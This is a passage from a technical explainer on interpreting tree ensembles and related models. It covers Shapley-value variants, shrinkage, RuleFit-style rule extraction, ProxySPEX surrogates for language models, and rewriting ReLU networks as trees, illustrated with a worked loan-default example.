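The path-dependent version thus brings back the dependence on order that Shapley values were meant to remove. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with two trees that compute the same function and are almost equally good by the usual splitting criteria. The top-ranked variable differs between the two trees for at least 27% of the inputs. More data would not help, because the path-dependent values don't converge to the interventional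 ones. The path-dependent and interventional values agree if the inputs are independent, as in the original loan data.

The interventional version depends only on the model's outputs, but it evaluates the model on combinations of values that may rarely occur. An alternative averages over only the people who share the known values. This preserves the correlations in the data, but Filom and colleagues note that it can give credit to a variable the model does not use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), practitioners now widely recognize that TreeSHAP's two versions disagree when inputs are correlated. The popular boosting libraries XGBoost and LightGBM still use the path-dependent version.

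Liu and colleagues compute the interventional averages faster, starting from the regression on leaf indicators. To find v(debt) for someone with high debt, their FastPD algorithm drops leaf B, whose conditions include low debt. It then multiplies each remaining leaf's score by the share of people who meet the leaf's other conditions and adds the results. For the original loan data, this gives 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.35. FastPD's computing time grows in proportion to the amount of background data plus the number of predictions to explain, whereas interventional TreeSHAP's grows with their product. Because FastPD finds v for every set of variables, it can also report main effects and interactions separately.

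### Shrinking the splits

Because each split has one coefficient, an analyst can also use regression methods to improve the tree. Ridge regression, a standard remedy for overfitting, adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. When the features are orthogonal, this divides each least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ/N, where N is the number of cases that reach the split. The coefficients of splits with little data therefore shrink most.

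*Hierarchical Shrinkage* (Agarwal, Tan and colleagues, 2022) applies this to finished trees. With λ = 100, the largest value in the paper's tests, the income term for leaf C falls from 0.13 to 0.13/1.5 = 0.087 and the debt term from 0.24 to 0.24/2 = 0.12. The new score is 0.437. Ridge regression on leaf indicators, which is similar to what XGBoost does, instead shrinks each leaf's value directly towards the overall average, without using the groups in between.

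| Leaf | Original score | Split features, λ = 100 | Leaf indicators, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.165 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.237 | 0.219 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.437 | 0.336 |

The penalty makes the choice of coding matter, because equations that give the same predictions can incur different penalties. Even the order of the splits now affects the predictions. With the same penalty, the tree that splits on debt first gives applicants with low income and high debt a score of 0.421 instead of 0.437.

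The team tested shrinkage on eight classification and eight regression data sets, choosing λ by cross-validation. For CART trees with 15 leaves, it improved a standard measure of ranking accuracy by an average of 6.2% in classification and improved R² by an average of 9.8% in regression. It did not reduce accuracy on any data set, and it tended to do better than shrinking the leaves directly. The gains were usually larger for small data sets and large trees.

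Shrinkage also made explanations more stable. When the team trained random forests on 100 random subsets of a breast cancer data set, the Shapley values varied less with shrinkage. A variable's Shapley values also depended less on the values of other variables, which suggests that some of the interactions in the original forests were noise.

### RF+ and MDI+

Trees need a large number of leaves to represent additive functions, as the previous section explained. RF+, the method that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper, addresses this by adding the original variables to the regression on split features. A steady effect of age, for example, then needs one coefficient instead of many splits. The method starts with an ordinary random forest and refits each tree as follows:

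1. Compute the tree's split features for all the training data, including cases that the forest left out when growing this tree.
2. Add each original variable that the tree uses.
3. Fit a penalized regression, such as ridge regression for numbers or penalized logistic regression for classes.

RF+ averages the predictions of the refitted trees. It fits one regression across all leaves, so the whole data set contributes to the estimate of a steady effect. Tang, Levina and Zhu contrast this with model trees, which fit a separate regression in every leaf. Their *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2026) extends RF+ to people connected by a network, such as students and their friends. It adds a term for each person and a penalty that makes the terms of connected people more similar.

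Agarwal and colleagues tested RF+ on 24 regression tasks. Each task was to predict how cancer cells respond to one drug from the activity of 5,000 genes. RF+ had a higher average test R² than a random forest on 23 of them. For the 18 drugs where the forest's R² was above 0.1, the average relative improvement was 4.4%. All 24 tasks use the same 472 cell lines, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate data sets would. RF+ was also tested on four classification data sets, where it improved one accuracy measure on all four and another on three.

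MDI+ is the matching importance score. To score a variable, it keeps that variable's split features and original values, and sets all other inputs to their averages. It then compares the resulting predictions with the outcomes, using R² or another measure. Each prediction uses coefficients estimated without the case being predicted, which counters the advantage of variables with many splits. However, the original variables are not orthogonal to the split features, so the scores no longer have to add up to the model's R².

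To test the rankings, the team took the input variables from four real data sets and simulated outcomes that depended on a few of them. MDI+ separated relevant from irrelevant variables better than MDI, TreeSHAP and two other measures, often by more than 10% over the next best measure. Its advantage was largest when the data were noisy. Three of the four formulas for the outcome contained linear terms, which suit a method that includes the original variables, but MDI+ also performed best on the fourth.

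For all but one of the gene–drug links that the original study of the drug data had identified, MDI+ ranked the gene among the top five for its drug. The exception was MDM2, which MDI+ ranked 17th and the other measures ranked between 22nd and 53rd. MDI+ was also the most stable measure for 22 of the 24 drugs, with the fewest different genes in its top ten over 32 random divisions of the data into training and test sets.

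### Local MDI+

MDI+ ranks variables for a whole data set. *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to single predictions by fitting the same kind of penalized regression and summing each variable's terms. If the regression uses a single tree, no penalty and none of the original variables, this gives the Saabas attribution, which is +0.13 and +0.24 for leaf C. The scores therefore still depend on the order of the splits, although a forest averages over trees with different orders. They also explain the refitted regression, whose predictions can differ from those of the original forest.

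Local MDI, a different method with a similar name from Sutera and colleagues, records how much the impurity changes at each split along an input's path. On the path to leaf C, the outcome's variance rises from 0.177 to 0.230 at the income split and to 0.240 at the debt split. Income and debt therefore get negative scores, −0.053 and −0.010, although both raise the predicted risk. Averaged over all applicants, the scores equal the ordinary MDI.

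Liang and colleagues compared Local MDI+ with Local MDI, TreeSHAP and LIME on six regression and six classification data sets. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for randomly altered inputs. For each case, they kept only the variables that a method ranked highest, replaced the others with their averages, and trained a new forest on the result. The table gives each method's average rank by the new forest's accuracy, where 1 is best.

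| Method | Top 10% of variables kept | Top 20% kept | Top 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local MDI+ | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.42 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Local MDI | 3.75 | 3.83 | 3.75 |

This test measures how well a method finds variables that predict the outcome. The original forest may have relied on different variables, so a method could do well here without explaining the forest accurately. The same caution applies to the simulation with correlated variables, which Liang and colleagues repeated for single predictions. When the correlation was very strong, only Local MDI+ still ranked the six relevant variables highest.

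Local MDI+ also produced the most consistent rankings when the team retrained the forests with different random seeds. Removing parts of the method showed that the original variables contributed most to this consistency. Adding them to a version that already used the left-out cases improved its average stability rank from 2.75 to 1.33, and adding the penalized regression improved it only slightly further, to 1.17.

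The extra regressions take time. On four data sets, with 100 trees and at least five cases per leaf, Local MDI+ took 0.011 to 0.045 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.007 to 0.010 for TreeSHAP and 0.11 to 0.24 for LIME. Most of Local MDI+'s time goes to fitting the regressions, which happens only once per model, so explaining further predictions from the same model is fast.

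## Sparse linear models built from the rules of many trees

Every tree is linear in its leaf indicators, so a tree ensemble is a linear model in the leaf indicators of all its trees, but it has far too many terms to read. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) gives the example of 500 trees, each six levels deep. Each tree has up to 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so describing the ensemble takes up to 500 × 64 = 32,000 rules, many with six conditions.

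Statisticians have standard ways of shortening a linear model with too many variables, and several methods apply them to the rules of an ensemble.

### RuleFit

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced the best-known of these methods, RuleFit. It works in four steps:

1. Grow an ensemble of small trees by a form of boosting, each on a random part of the data. Tree sizes vary at random, so some rules have one condition and others have several.
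2. Turn every node except the root into a rule. Each split creates two nodes, so a tree with t leaves supplies 2(t − 1) rules. The loan tree supplies four: high income, low income, leaf B and leaf C.
3. Add the original variables, after capping extreme values and rescaling each variable to vary about as much as a typical rule.
4. Fit one regression to all of these variables, with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients.

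The model is

F(x) = a₀ + Σₖ aₖrₖ(x) + Σⱼ bⱼxⱼ

where each r is a rule and each x is an original variable. The coefficients minimize

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ × (Σₖ |aₖ| + Σⱼ |bⱼ|)

where L measures the error for one training case, for example as (y − F)². The second part is called an L1 penalty, and a regression that uses it with squared errors is known as the lasso. Cross-validation usually sets λ.

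Ridge regression rarely makes a coefficient exactly zero, because its penalty on a tiny coefficient is negligible. An L1 penalty adds λ to the penalized error for each unit of a coefficient's size, however small the coefficient is. A rule therefore enters the model only if its coefficient reduces the error by more than λ per unit.

The loan data show how this works. Suppose the ensemble consists of the income-first tree and the debt-first tree, each with three leaves. They supply eight rules, but leaf C appears in both, so seven are different. With squared errors, these coefficients minimize the objective:

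| λ | Intercept | Low income | Low income and high debt | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Close to 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

As the penalty falls, the rule for leaf C enters the model first, followed by the rule for low income. The last row is the loan tree's own equation. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain nonzero. With λ = 10, applicants in leaf C get a score of 0.475, although their default rate is 0.60.

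The model includes the original variables because trees need many leaves to represent additive functions. Friedman and Popescu simulated an outcome that depended on five inputs in a strongly non-linear way and on 30 others linearly. A model with both rules and original variables had smaller errors than a model with only rules or only original variables. RF+ later included the original variables for the same reason.

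On 100 simulated regression problems, RuleFit was slightly more accurate on average than boosted trees. It started from 5,000 rules and typically kept about 10% of them, which still leaves about 500, too many for a person to keep in mind.

### Choosing the rules and their length together

Most later methods keep the 0/1 rules but select them differently. *Tree Ensembles with Rule Structured Horseshoe Regularization* (Nalenz and Villani, 2018) replaces the L1 penalty with a Bayesian one that shrinks noise strongly but large effects very little. FIRE (2023) uses a penalty with a similar aim. *SR4-Fit* (2026) still begins by turning every path from root to leaf into a 0/1 variable.

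Selecting whole rules does not help if each rule is hard to read. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, add that RuleFit tends to predict poorly when the trees are deep and the inputs are highly correlated. The 2025 estimator of Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko therefore decides which rules to keep and where to cut each one off. For every node i of every tree t, it chooses a yes/no variable z, which records whether a rule ends at that node, and a weight w. It minimizes

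½ ‖y − Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢₜMᵢₜ‖² + (1/2γ) Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢₜ²

subject to three conditions:

- **Valid cuts.** If a rule ends at a node, no other rule may end further down the same branch. In symbols, the sum of z over the nodes below node i is at most (number of nodes below i) × (1 − zᵢₜ).
- **A budget.** Σₜ Σᵢ aᵢₜzᵢₜ ≤ K, where a is the cost of ending a rule at that node.
- **No hidden rules.** wᵢₜ = 0 whenever zᵢₜ = 0.

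Here y is the column of outcomes minus their overall mean. The column Mᵢₜ contains the node's average of y for cases in the node, and 0 for all others. The first part of the objective is the squared error, and the second is a ridge penalty whose strength depends on γ. If every node counts as 1 towards the limit K, K is the maximum number of rules. If each node counts as its depth instead, K limits the total number of conditions, which favours short rules.

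Applied to the loan tree without the ridge penalty, the estimator gives:

| Rules allowed | Rules chosen | Score in A | Score in B | Score in C | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.155 |
| 2 | A and C | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.202 |
| 3 | A, B and C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

Applicants who match no rule get the overall rate of 0.23. The lasso combined low income with leaf C, which is not allowed here because leaf C lies below the low-income node. Rules from the same tree therefore never overlap.

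Finding the best set of nodes is a hard combinatorial problem. For an ensemble with about 1,500 nodes and 1,000 training cases, neither of two commercial solvers found an optimal solution within three hours, while the paper's own algorithm took 1.7 seconds. It replaces the squared error with a set of linear lower bounds and adds new ones until the solution is provably optimal. A faster approximate version handles 100,000 nodes and computes models of many sizes in a few minutes.

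The team also proved a bound on the prediction error for the training inputs. When K limits the number of rules, the error exceeds, up to a constant factor, that of the best possible combination within the budget by at most about σ²KD log(np)/n. Here σ² is the noise variance, D the maximum depth of the trees, p the number of variables and n the number of cases. If K limits the number of conditions instead, the factor D disappears.

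### How much accuracy ten rules keep

The team's main example predicts household income from the 2022 General Social Survey, which has 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables.

| Model | Rules | Test R² |
|---|---|---|
| One small tree | 4 | 0.28 |
| Boosted ensemble of 500 trees | 32,000 | 0.55 |
| Rules extracted from the ensemble | 10 | 0.50 |

Ten rules recover about four-fifths of the ensemble's advantage over the single tree. But the single tree has only four leaves, so part of the difference comes from its small size.

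The wider tests compare models of equal size on 25 regression data sets, using 10 to 25 rules extracted from boosted ensembles. The new estimator's test R² was about 8% higher than that of FIRE, the best competing method, for trees three levels deep, 20% higher for five levels and 50% higher for seven. It also beat three methods that build small tree models without extracting rules. With ten rules, its median loss of R² compared with the full ensemble was around 10%.

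The comparison may understate how well RuleFit performs with deep trees, because RuleFit could choose only full-length rules in these tests. Friedman and Popescu's original version could also choose the shorter rules that end at internal nodes.

These R² values measure how well the rules predict outcomes, but not their faithfulness, which is how closely they reproduce the ensemble's own outputs. A short list of rules could predict income well while relying on different variables from the ensemble. Bonasera and Carrizosa point out that papers on rule extraction usually report accuracy and neglect faithfulness.

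*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 12 methods, using 11 simulations and 67 real or benchmark data sets. No method was best on every criterion. Methods that came close to a forest's predictions did not always use the same variables. For regression, two rule-based methods, Node Harvest and SIRUS, matched the forest's variables well, but other methods matched its predictions better.

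### What a coefficient means when rules overlap

In a regression on a single tree's leaves, a coefficient can be the average outcome in its leaf. Rules from different trees overlap, so their coefficients do not have this meaning.

Suppose a model of the loan data uses the rule "high debt" from the debt-first tree and the rule "low income and high debt" from the income-first tree. The applicants then fall into three groups.

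| Rules that apply | Applicants | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (low debt) | 120 | 0.15 |
| Only "high debt" | 40 | 0.10 |
| Both | 40 | 0.60 |

Least squares matches all three rates:

score = 0.15 − 0.05 × HighDebt + 0.50 × (LowIncome × HighDebt)

High debt has a negative coefficient, although applicants with high debt default at a rate of 0.35, more than twice the rate of everyone else. If "high debt" were the only rule, its coefficient would be +0.20. With the second rule in the model, the coefficient reflects only the difference between the 40 applicants with high debt and high incomes and the 120 with low debt. A loan officer who read the first rule as "high debt slightly lowers the risk" would be badly wrong about the other 40 applicants with high debt.

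The same problem affects a more realistic model in the 2025 paper, which predicts how many days patients stay in intensive care. Ten rules reached a test R² of 0.31, close to the 0.32 of an ensemble of 1,000 trees. The team presents the rules as a scorecard, on which a doctor adds up the days for each rule that applies. Four of the ten rules require that the patient was on a ventilator in the first 24 hours, and they add 2.93, 2.35, 3.05 and 1.65 days. Their other conditions differ, so a patient may match any number of the four. The scorecard makes predictions easy to calculate, but no single line gives the effect of being on a ventilator.

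Meinshausen (2010), in *Node harvest*, objects that the sign and size of a RuleFit coefficient are not directly related to the average outcome in its node. Node Harvest instead gives each node a non-negative weight, and the weights of the nodes that contain any given training case must add up to 1. Each prediction is then a weighted average of the nodes' average outcomes. For example, if the bank gave equal weight to the leaves of the income-first and debt-first trees, an applicant in leaf B would get a predicted default rate of ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.15 = 0.175, where 0.20 is the default rate in leaf B and 0.15 is the rate for everyone with low debt.

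These restrictions also set most weights to zero without an L1 penalty. In an example with 250 runs of a climate model, Node Harvest kept 14 of 1,000 candidate nodes. The restrictions can reduce accuracy, though. In Meinshausen's experience, Node Harvest works well on very noisy data, but rule ensembles such as RuleFit often predict better when the data contain little noise.

A method can also prevent the rules from overlapping. Bonasera and Carrizosa treat rule extraction as a set partitioning problem, in which exactly one chosen rule must cover each training case.

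### Arbitrary choices between similar rules

In the loan example, the lasso could have used "high income" instead of "low income". The equation

score = 0.20 − 0.10 × HighIncome + 0.40 × (LowIncome × HighDebt)

makes the same predictions as the last row of the RuleFit table, and its coefficients incur the same penalty. Which version the software returns is arbitrary. This tie is harmless because the two rules carry the same information, but an ensemble also contains many rules that are only almost the same, such as "income below $30,000" and "income below $31,000". Small changes in the data can then decide which of them the lasso selects.

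*Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) describes a result by Faletto and Bien for two highly correlated variables that matter equally and a third that matters less. As the amount of data grows, the lasso selects each of the two important variables in about half of the random subsamples but selects the less important one in nearly all of them. Ranking the variables by how often the lasso selects them would therefore put the least important one first.

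In *MOSS*, Liu and Mazumder (2025) demonstrate the problem with rules. They split the Galaxy data set into training and test data in five different ways and extracted a small set of rules each time.

| Method | Average test R² | Rules found all five times |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0.85 | 0 |
| SIRUS | 0.74 | 2 |
| MOSS | 0.83 | 4 |

Two rules count as the same only if their variables and cut-offs match exactly, so the five RuleFit models may have been more alike than the zero suggests. Still, a different random split of the data would have given a researcher different rules to publish as a finding about galaxies.

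SIRUS grows a forest in which cut-offs can take only a few values, and keeps the rules that occur most often. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends it to regression and weights the selected rules using ridge regression with non-negative coefficients. The selection step does not account for how well the rules predict together, which may explain the low R² in the table. MOSS also counts how often each rule occurs, but searches for the set of rules with the smallest squared error among sets whose combined frequency exceeds a threshold.

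Liu and Mazumder compared sets of 15 rules on 30 regression data sets. SIRUS was the most stable method but one of the least accurate, while FIRE was among the most accurate and least stable. A version of MOSS with a high threshold had a 2% lower R² than FIRE, but its stability score was 190% higher. Choosing stable rules therefore need not reduce accuracy much. However, a rule that recurs in every sample can still have a misleading coefficient, because stable rules can overlap.

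### Richer models inside the leaves

Instead of combining many trees, some methods keep one tree and replace the constant in each leaf with something richer. Shen, Dong and Priebe (2025), in *Decision Tree Embedding by Leaf-Means*, use the average inputs of the training cases in each leaf, instead of their average outcome. They turn an input x into one new variable per leaf:

zⱼ = x · μⱼ + bⱼ

where μⱼ is the average input in leaf j, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and bⱼ is a constant. The new variables go into linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier.

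The final prediction doesn't use the tree's yes/no tests, so it is linear in the original inputs. In the loan data, let L be 1 for low income and H be 1 for high debt. The average values of (L, H) are (0, 0.4) in leaf A, (1, 0) in leaf B and (1, 1) in leaf C. Apart from constants, the new variables are 0.4H, L and L + H. None contains the product LH, so a linear classifier that uses them cannot represent the tree's interaction between income and debt.

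With one tree, the method was at least as accurate as an ordinary decision tree on 19 of 20 data sets. With three trees, it was clearly better than a 50-tree random forest on five and clearly worse on six. It is uncertain how much the trees contribute, because the comparison does not include discriminant analysis on the original inputs. If a tree has at least as many leaves as there are inputs, the new variables usually carry the same information as the inputs, and the classifier would draw the same boundary without a tree. Consistent with this, on the seven data sets where the tree had more than twice as many leaves as inputs, using three trees instead of one changed the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A tree with fewer leaves than inputs has more influence because it compresses the data.

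Leaf slopes, by contrast, keep the tree's splits. Sudjianto, in *Linear Models Hiding Inside Your Decision Tree* (2026), gives each leaf an intercept and a slope for every transformed input. If debt were measured in dollars, the score in leaf C could keep rising with debt instead of staying at 0.60. This is still one linear model, because each leaf's variables are zero for cases in other leaves. However, a tree with eight leaves and five inputs needs 8 × (1 + 5) = 48 coefficients instead of eight.

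Sudjianto tested this on recordings of four English vowels, with 556 samples. Adding slopes barely changed the ranking accuracy, which rose from 0.986 to 0.989 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The probabilities improved much more, as their Brier score, a measure of squared error, fell from 0.098 to 0.061 on the test data.

The method first transforms the inputs according to which variables share a path in the tree. This step is questionable because it treats the vowels' class numbers, 0 to 3, as quantities, so numbering the vowels differently would change the transformation. It also forces the two most important sound frequencies to have the same slope within each leaf. A reader of the post asked whether slopes on the untransformed inputs would work as well, but Sudjianto's test does not include that comparison.

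The study by Mairhöfer and colleagues provides broader evidence for leaf slopes. For regression, SLIM was the best method overall at reproducing a forest's predictions. It fits a linear model in each leaf and chooses its splits to make those models fit well.

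## Trees as explanations of neural networks

Trees can also help explain neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. An analyst can either fit trees to a network's outputs to get a surrogate model, or rewrite certain kinds of network exactly as a tree.

### Fitting trees to a language model

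A language model's response to a prompt often depends on combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". A model that rates this sentence as positive switches to negative if "never" is hidden. Methods that give each word one score assign a positive score to both "never" and "fails", and don't show that the words have this effect only together.

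Checking every combination is impractical, since 100 words contain about 75 million sets of five. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use boosted trees to find the few sets that matter. Their method explains the response to one prompt at a time:

1. Replace a random selection of words with a placeholder, hiding each word with probability one half. Record a number that summarizes the model's output, and repeat this for many different selections. For a classifier, the number is the score of a class. For generated text, it measures how likely the model would be to give its original answer to the masked prompt.
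2. Fit boosted trees that predict this number from 0/1 variables, one per word, which are 1 if the word is visible.
3. Convert the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients, one for each set of words, and keep only the largest. In two of the tests, about 200 were enough.
4. Re-estimate these coefficients by regression on the recorded outputs, if cross-validation shows that this helps.

The inputs can also be whole sentences or patches of an image.

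Trees are a sensible choice only if a greedy algorithm can find the interactions. Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 examples from each of two tasks, using SPEX, an earlier method that does not use trees. For every set of inputs with a large coefficient, they removed one input at a time and checked whether the smaller set also had a large coefficient. More than 80% of the smaller sets did. Boosted trees can build such interactions one variable at a time, as the loan tree does. In a simulation where sets of five inputs mattered but their subsets did not, boosted trees performed poorly, as the earlier results on pure interactions would suggest.

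### From a tree to Fourier coefficients

The Fourier expansion of a function of 0/1 variables first recodes each variable as 1 or −1. It then writes the function as a sum of products, with one coefficient F(T) for each set of variables T. Each coefficient is an average over all 2ⁿ combinations of the n variables:

F(T) = average of [output × product of the recoded variables in T]

With a tree, the coefficients can be found without listing all the combinations. The algorithm starts at the leaves, where the only coefficient is the constant term, which equals the leaf's output. At a split on a variable x, it combines the coefficients from the two branches. If a set of variables has coefficient v₀ in the branch where x = 0 and v₁ in the branch where x = 1, its combined coefficient is (v₀ + v₁)/2, and the coefficient of the same set with x added is (v₀ − v₁)/2. A coefficient that is missing from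 one branch counts as zero.

For the loan tree, with L for low income and H for high debt as before, the calculation has two steps:

- **Debt split.** The leaves have outputs of 0.20 and 0.60, so the constant is 0.40 and the debt coefficient is −0.20.
- **Income split.** The high-income branch has only a constant, 0.10. Combining it with the other branch gives a constant of (0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25 and an income coefficient of (0.10 − 0.40)/2 = −0.15. The debt coefficient becomes (0 − 0.20)/2 = −0.10, and the coefficient for both variables is (0 + 0.20)/2 = +0.10.

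The tree is therefore

score = 0.25 − 0.15u − 0.10v + 0.10uv

where u is 1 for high income and −1 for low income, and v is 1 for low debt and −1 for high debt. For low income and high debt, this gives 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.60. The coefficients for income and debt are negative because the values coded as −1 are the ones that raise the risk.

The constant is 0.25 instead of the overall default rate of 0.23 because the expansion gives all four combinations of income and debt equal weight. Among the actual applicants, 60% have low debt, which lowers the average. Equal weights suit ProxySPEX because its random masks make every combination of visible and hidden words equally likely. With these weights, the expansion is the functional ANOVA decomposition from earlier.

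Splitting on debt first would give the same four coefficients, because they depend only on the scores, so the expansion avoids the Saabas method's dependence on split order. With equal weights, the variance of the scores is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant: 0.0225 + 0.0100 + 0.0100 = 0.0425. Dropping the interaction would therefore leave an additive surrogate with an R² of 0.0325/0.0425 = 0.76.

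A tree d levels deep has at most on the order of 4ᵈ non-zero coefficients, so the number of words in a prompt does not directly limit the method. Simple formulas convert these coefficients into other measures, including Shapley values. If high income and low debt are treated like hidden words, the Shapley values for an applicant in leaf C are 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt. They add up to 0.50, the difference between the scores of 0.60 and 0.10.

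### Faithfulness and the number of queries

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four data sets.

| Data set | Task | Inputs per example | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Rating film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | Answering questions about several Wikipedia articles | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| DROP | Answering questions that involve counting or arithmetic | 256–512 words | Llama |
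| MS-COCO | Matching images with captions | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

The paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the two question-answering tasks, but its appendix lists one with 3 billion. All of these models are small by current standards.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a lasso, a linear surrogate with one coefficient per input and no interactions. For each example, they measured faithfulness as the R² between the surrogate's predictions and the model's outputs on 1,000 new random masks. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average. The gap widened with more training masks, because the lasso stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to learn interactions. The lasso was a reasonably strong baseline, since SHAP values used as a linear surrogate had an R² below zero in earlier tests.

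ProxySPEX also helped find the inputs that mattered most to the output. Removing the inputs it selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by the linear surrogate.

ProxySPEX's main advantage over SPEX is that it needs fewer queries to the model. SPEX chooses its masks with an error-correcting code and needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions of up to five inputs among 100. In the review and image-caption tests, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth as many queries. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for reviews and fivefold for images, because fitting the trees also takes time.

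### Interactions between attention heads

The inputs to a surrogate can also be parts of the network itself. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to study attention heads, the components that let a language model combine information from different positions in a text. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, on multiple-choice questions about US history.

They examined three groups of three layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the network. Each group has 96 attention heads. For 5,000 random selections of these heads, they set the outputs of the group's other heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 120 questions. This took about two and a half hours per group on one graphics processor. They then fitted ProxySPEX and a lasso to the results, and used each surrogate to choose which heads to keep.

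On the remaining 111 questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with the lasso, for all three groups and at every level of pruning shown. They also beat the best of 5,000 random selections. A single question changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, so small gaps between methods mean little. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a much larger share of the surrogate's variance in the later layers.

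This experiment changes the inside of the network, so it provides more direct evidence of how the network works than masking words does. It shows which combinations of heads affect accuracy on these questions, but not what the heads compute. Butler and colleagues present their method as a complement to research that tries to find that out.

### What a surrogate can claim

Faithfulness depends on the inputs used to measure it. As shown earlier, the interaction's share of the loan tree's variance changes with the population, so the R² of the best additive surrogate is 0.76 with equal weights, 0.73 for the original applicants and 0.89 for those with correlated income and debt. The surrogate scores highest for the last group because few of those applicants have the combinations on which it fails worst.

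For ProxySPEX, the population consists of randomly masked prompts. A random mask of a 256-word review almost always leaves between 96 and 160 words visible. We can learn little from an R² measured on such masks about what happens if someone changes one word of the complete review, which many users of an explanation would want to know. The outputs also depend on how the placeholder for masked words affects the model, and this placeholder seldom appears so often in normal text.

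Even on the right population, a high average does not guarantee a good explanation of every case. The additive surrogate for the loan tree, like the additive regression in the first section, gets the effect of debt wrong for every applicant.

A perfectly faithful surrogate could still work differently from the model it explains. The income-first and debt-first trees give identical scores, so scores alone cannot determine which of them a bank uses. For the same reason, a boosted tree that splits on "never" and then on "fails" does not show that the language model processes the words in that order. The surrogate supports the claim that hiding both words has a different effect on the model's output from the sum of the effects of hiding each one. If the trees fit poorly, even this claim is uncertain, as Butler and colleagues acknowledge.

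### Trees and linear models on the same concepts

Alternatively, the tree can make the decision itself, so that step needs no surrogate. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that chooses its next action from a camera image. A neural network first converts the image into values between 0 and 1 for concepts such as "the microwave door is open" and "the bread is inside the microwave". A decision tree then uses these values to choose the action.

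To test whether the tree itself made a difference, Wen and colleagues replaced it with a sparse linear classifier on the same concepts. Both models could also use the concept values from the previous step. The table shows the average share of each task the robot completed before its first mistake.

| Task | Completed, linear model | Completed, tree | Concept coefficients per action, linear model | Tests per decision, tree |
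|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 100% | 95% | 15.7 | 3.2 |
| Heating bread | 80% | 85% | 19.0 | 3.8 |
| Preparing cola | 87% | 95% | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| Brewing coffee | 18% | 37% | 18.7 | 5.8 |

The linear model did better than the tree on the simplest task but worse on the other three. Without information from the previous step, the tree was ahead on all four tasks by 6 to 10 percentage points. The result for coffee is uncertain because the tree's performance had a standard deviation of 17 points across five training runs.

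The tree probably does better because the right action depends on combinations of concepts. Whether to open or close the microwave depends on both the door and the bread, but a linear classifier can only add up separate contributions from each.

The last two columns favour the tree partly because its figure covers only the tests on the path to one decision, while the linear model's figure covers all the coefficients that could affect an action. The complete coffee tree has about 55 splits.

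The short paths do help with finding mistakes. In one case, the bread was in the microwave, but the robot chose to open the door instead of closing it. The path showed that the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. Setting the value to 1 led to the right action. The tree made its own step easy to check, but the mistake came from the neural network that supplied the value, and the tree does not explain that network.

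### Rewriting a network as a tree

Some networks can be rewritten exactly as trees. The most common examples use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is on and outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive, and otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function of its inputs. The inputs that produce the same pattern form a region, which acts as a leaf that holds a linear function instead of a constant.

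A network with a single ReLU can reproduce the loan scores:

score = 0.10 + 0.10L + 0.40 × max(0, L + H − 1)

The unit is on only if income is low and debt is high. Written as a tree, the network has one split and two leaves:

- If L + H > 1, the score is −0.30 + 0.50L + 0.40H.
- Otherwise, the score is 0.10 + 0.10L.

Splits like this one, on a weighted sum of several variables, are called oblique. The ordinary loan tree needs three leaves because its splits use one variable at a time and its leaves have no slopes.

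*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) describes the general procedure for networks with several layers. The tree tests the units of the first layer one after another. Once these tests determine which units are on, the inputs to the second layer are linear functions of the original inputs, so each second-layer unit provides another oblique split, with weights that differ between branches. A network with d hidden units becomes a tree d levels deep, with up to 2ᵈ leaves. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) later formally proved that every layered ReLU network has an equivalent tree with linear leaves.

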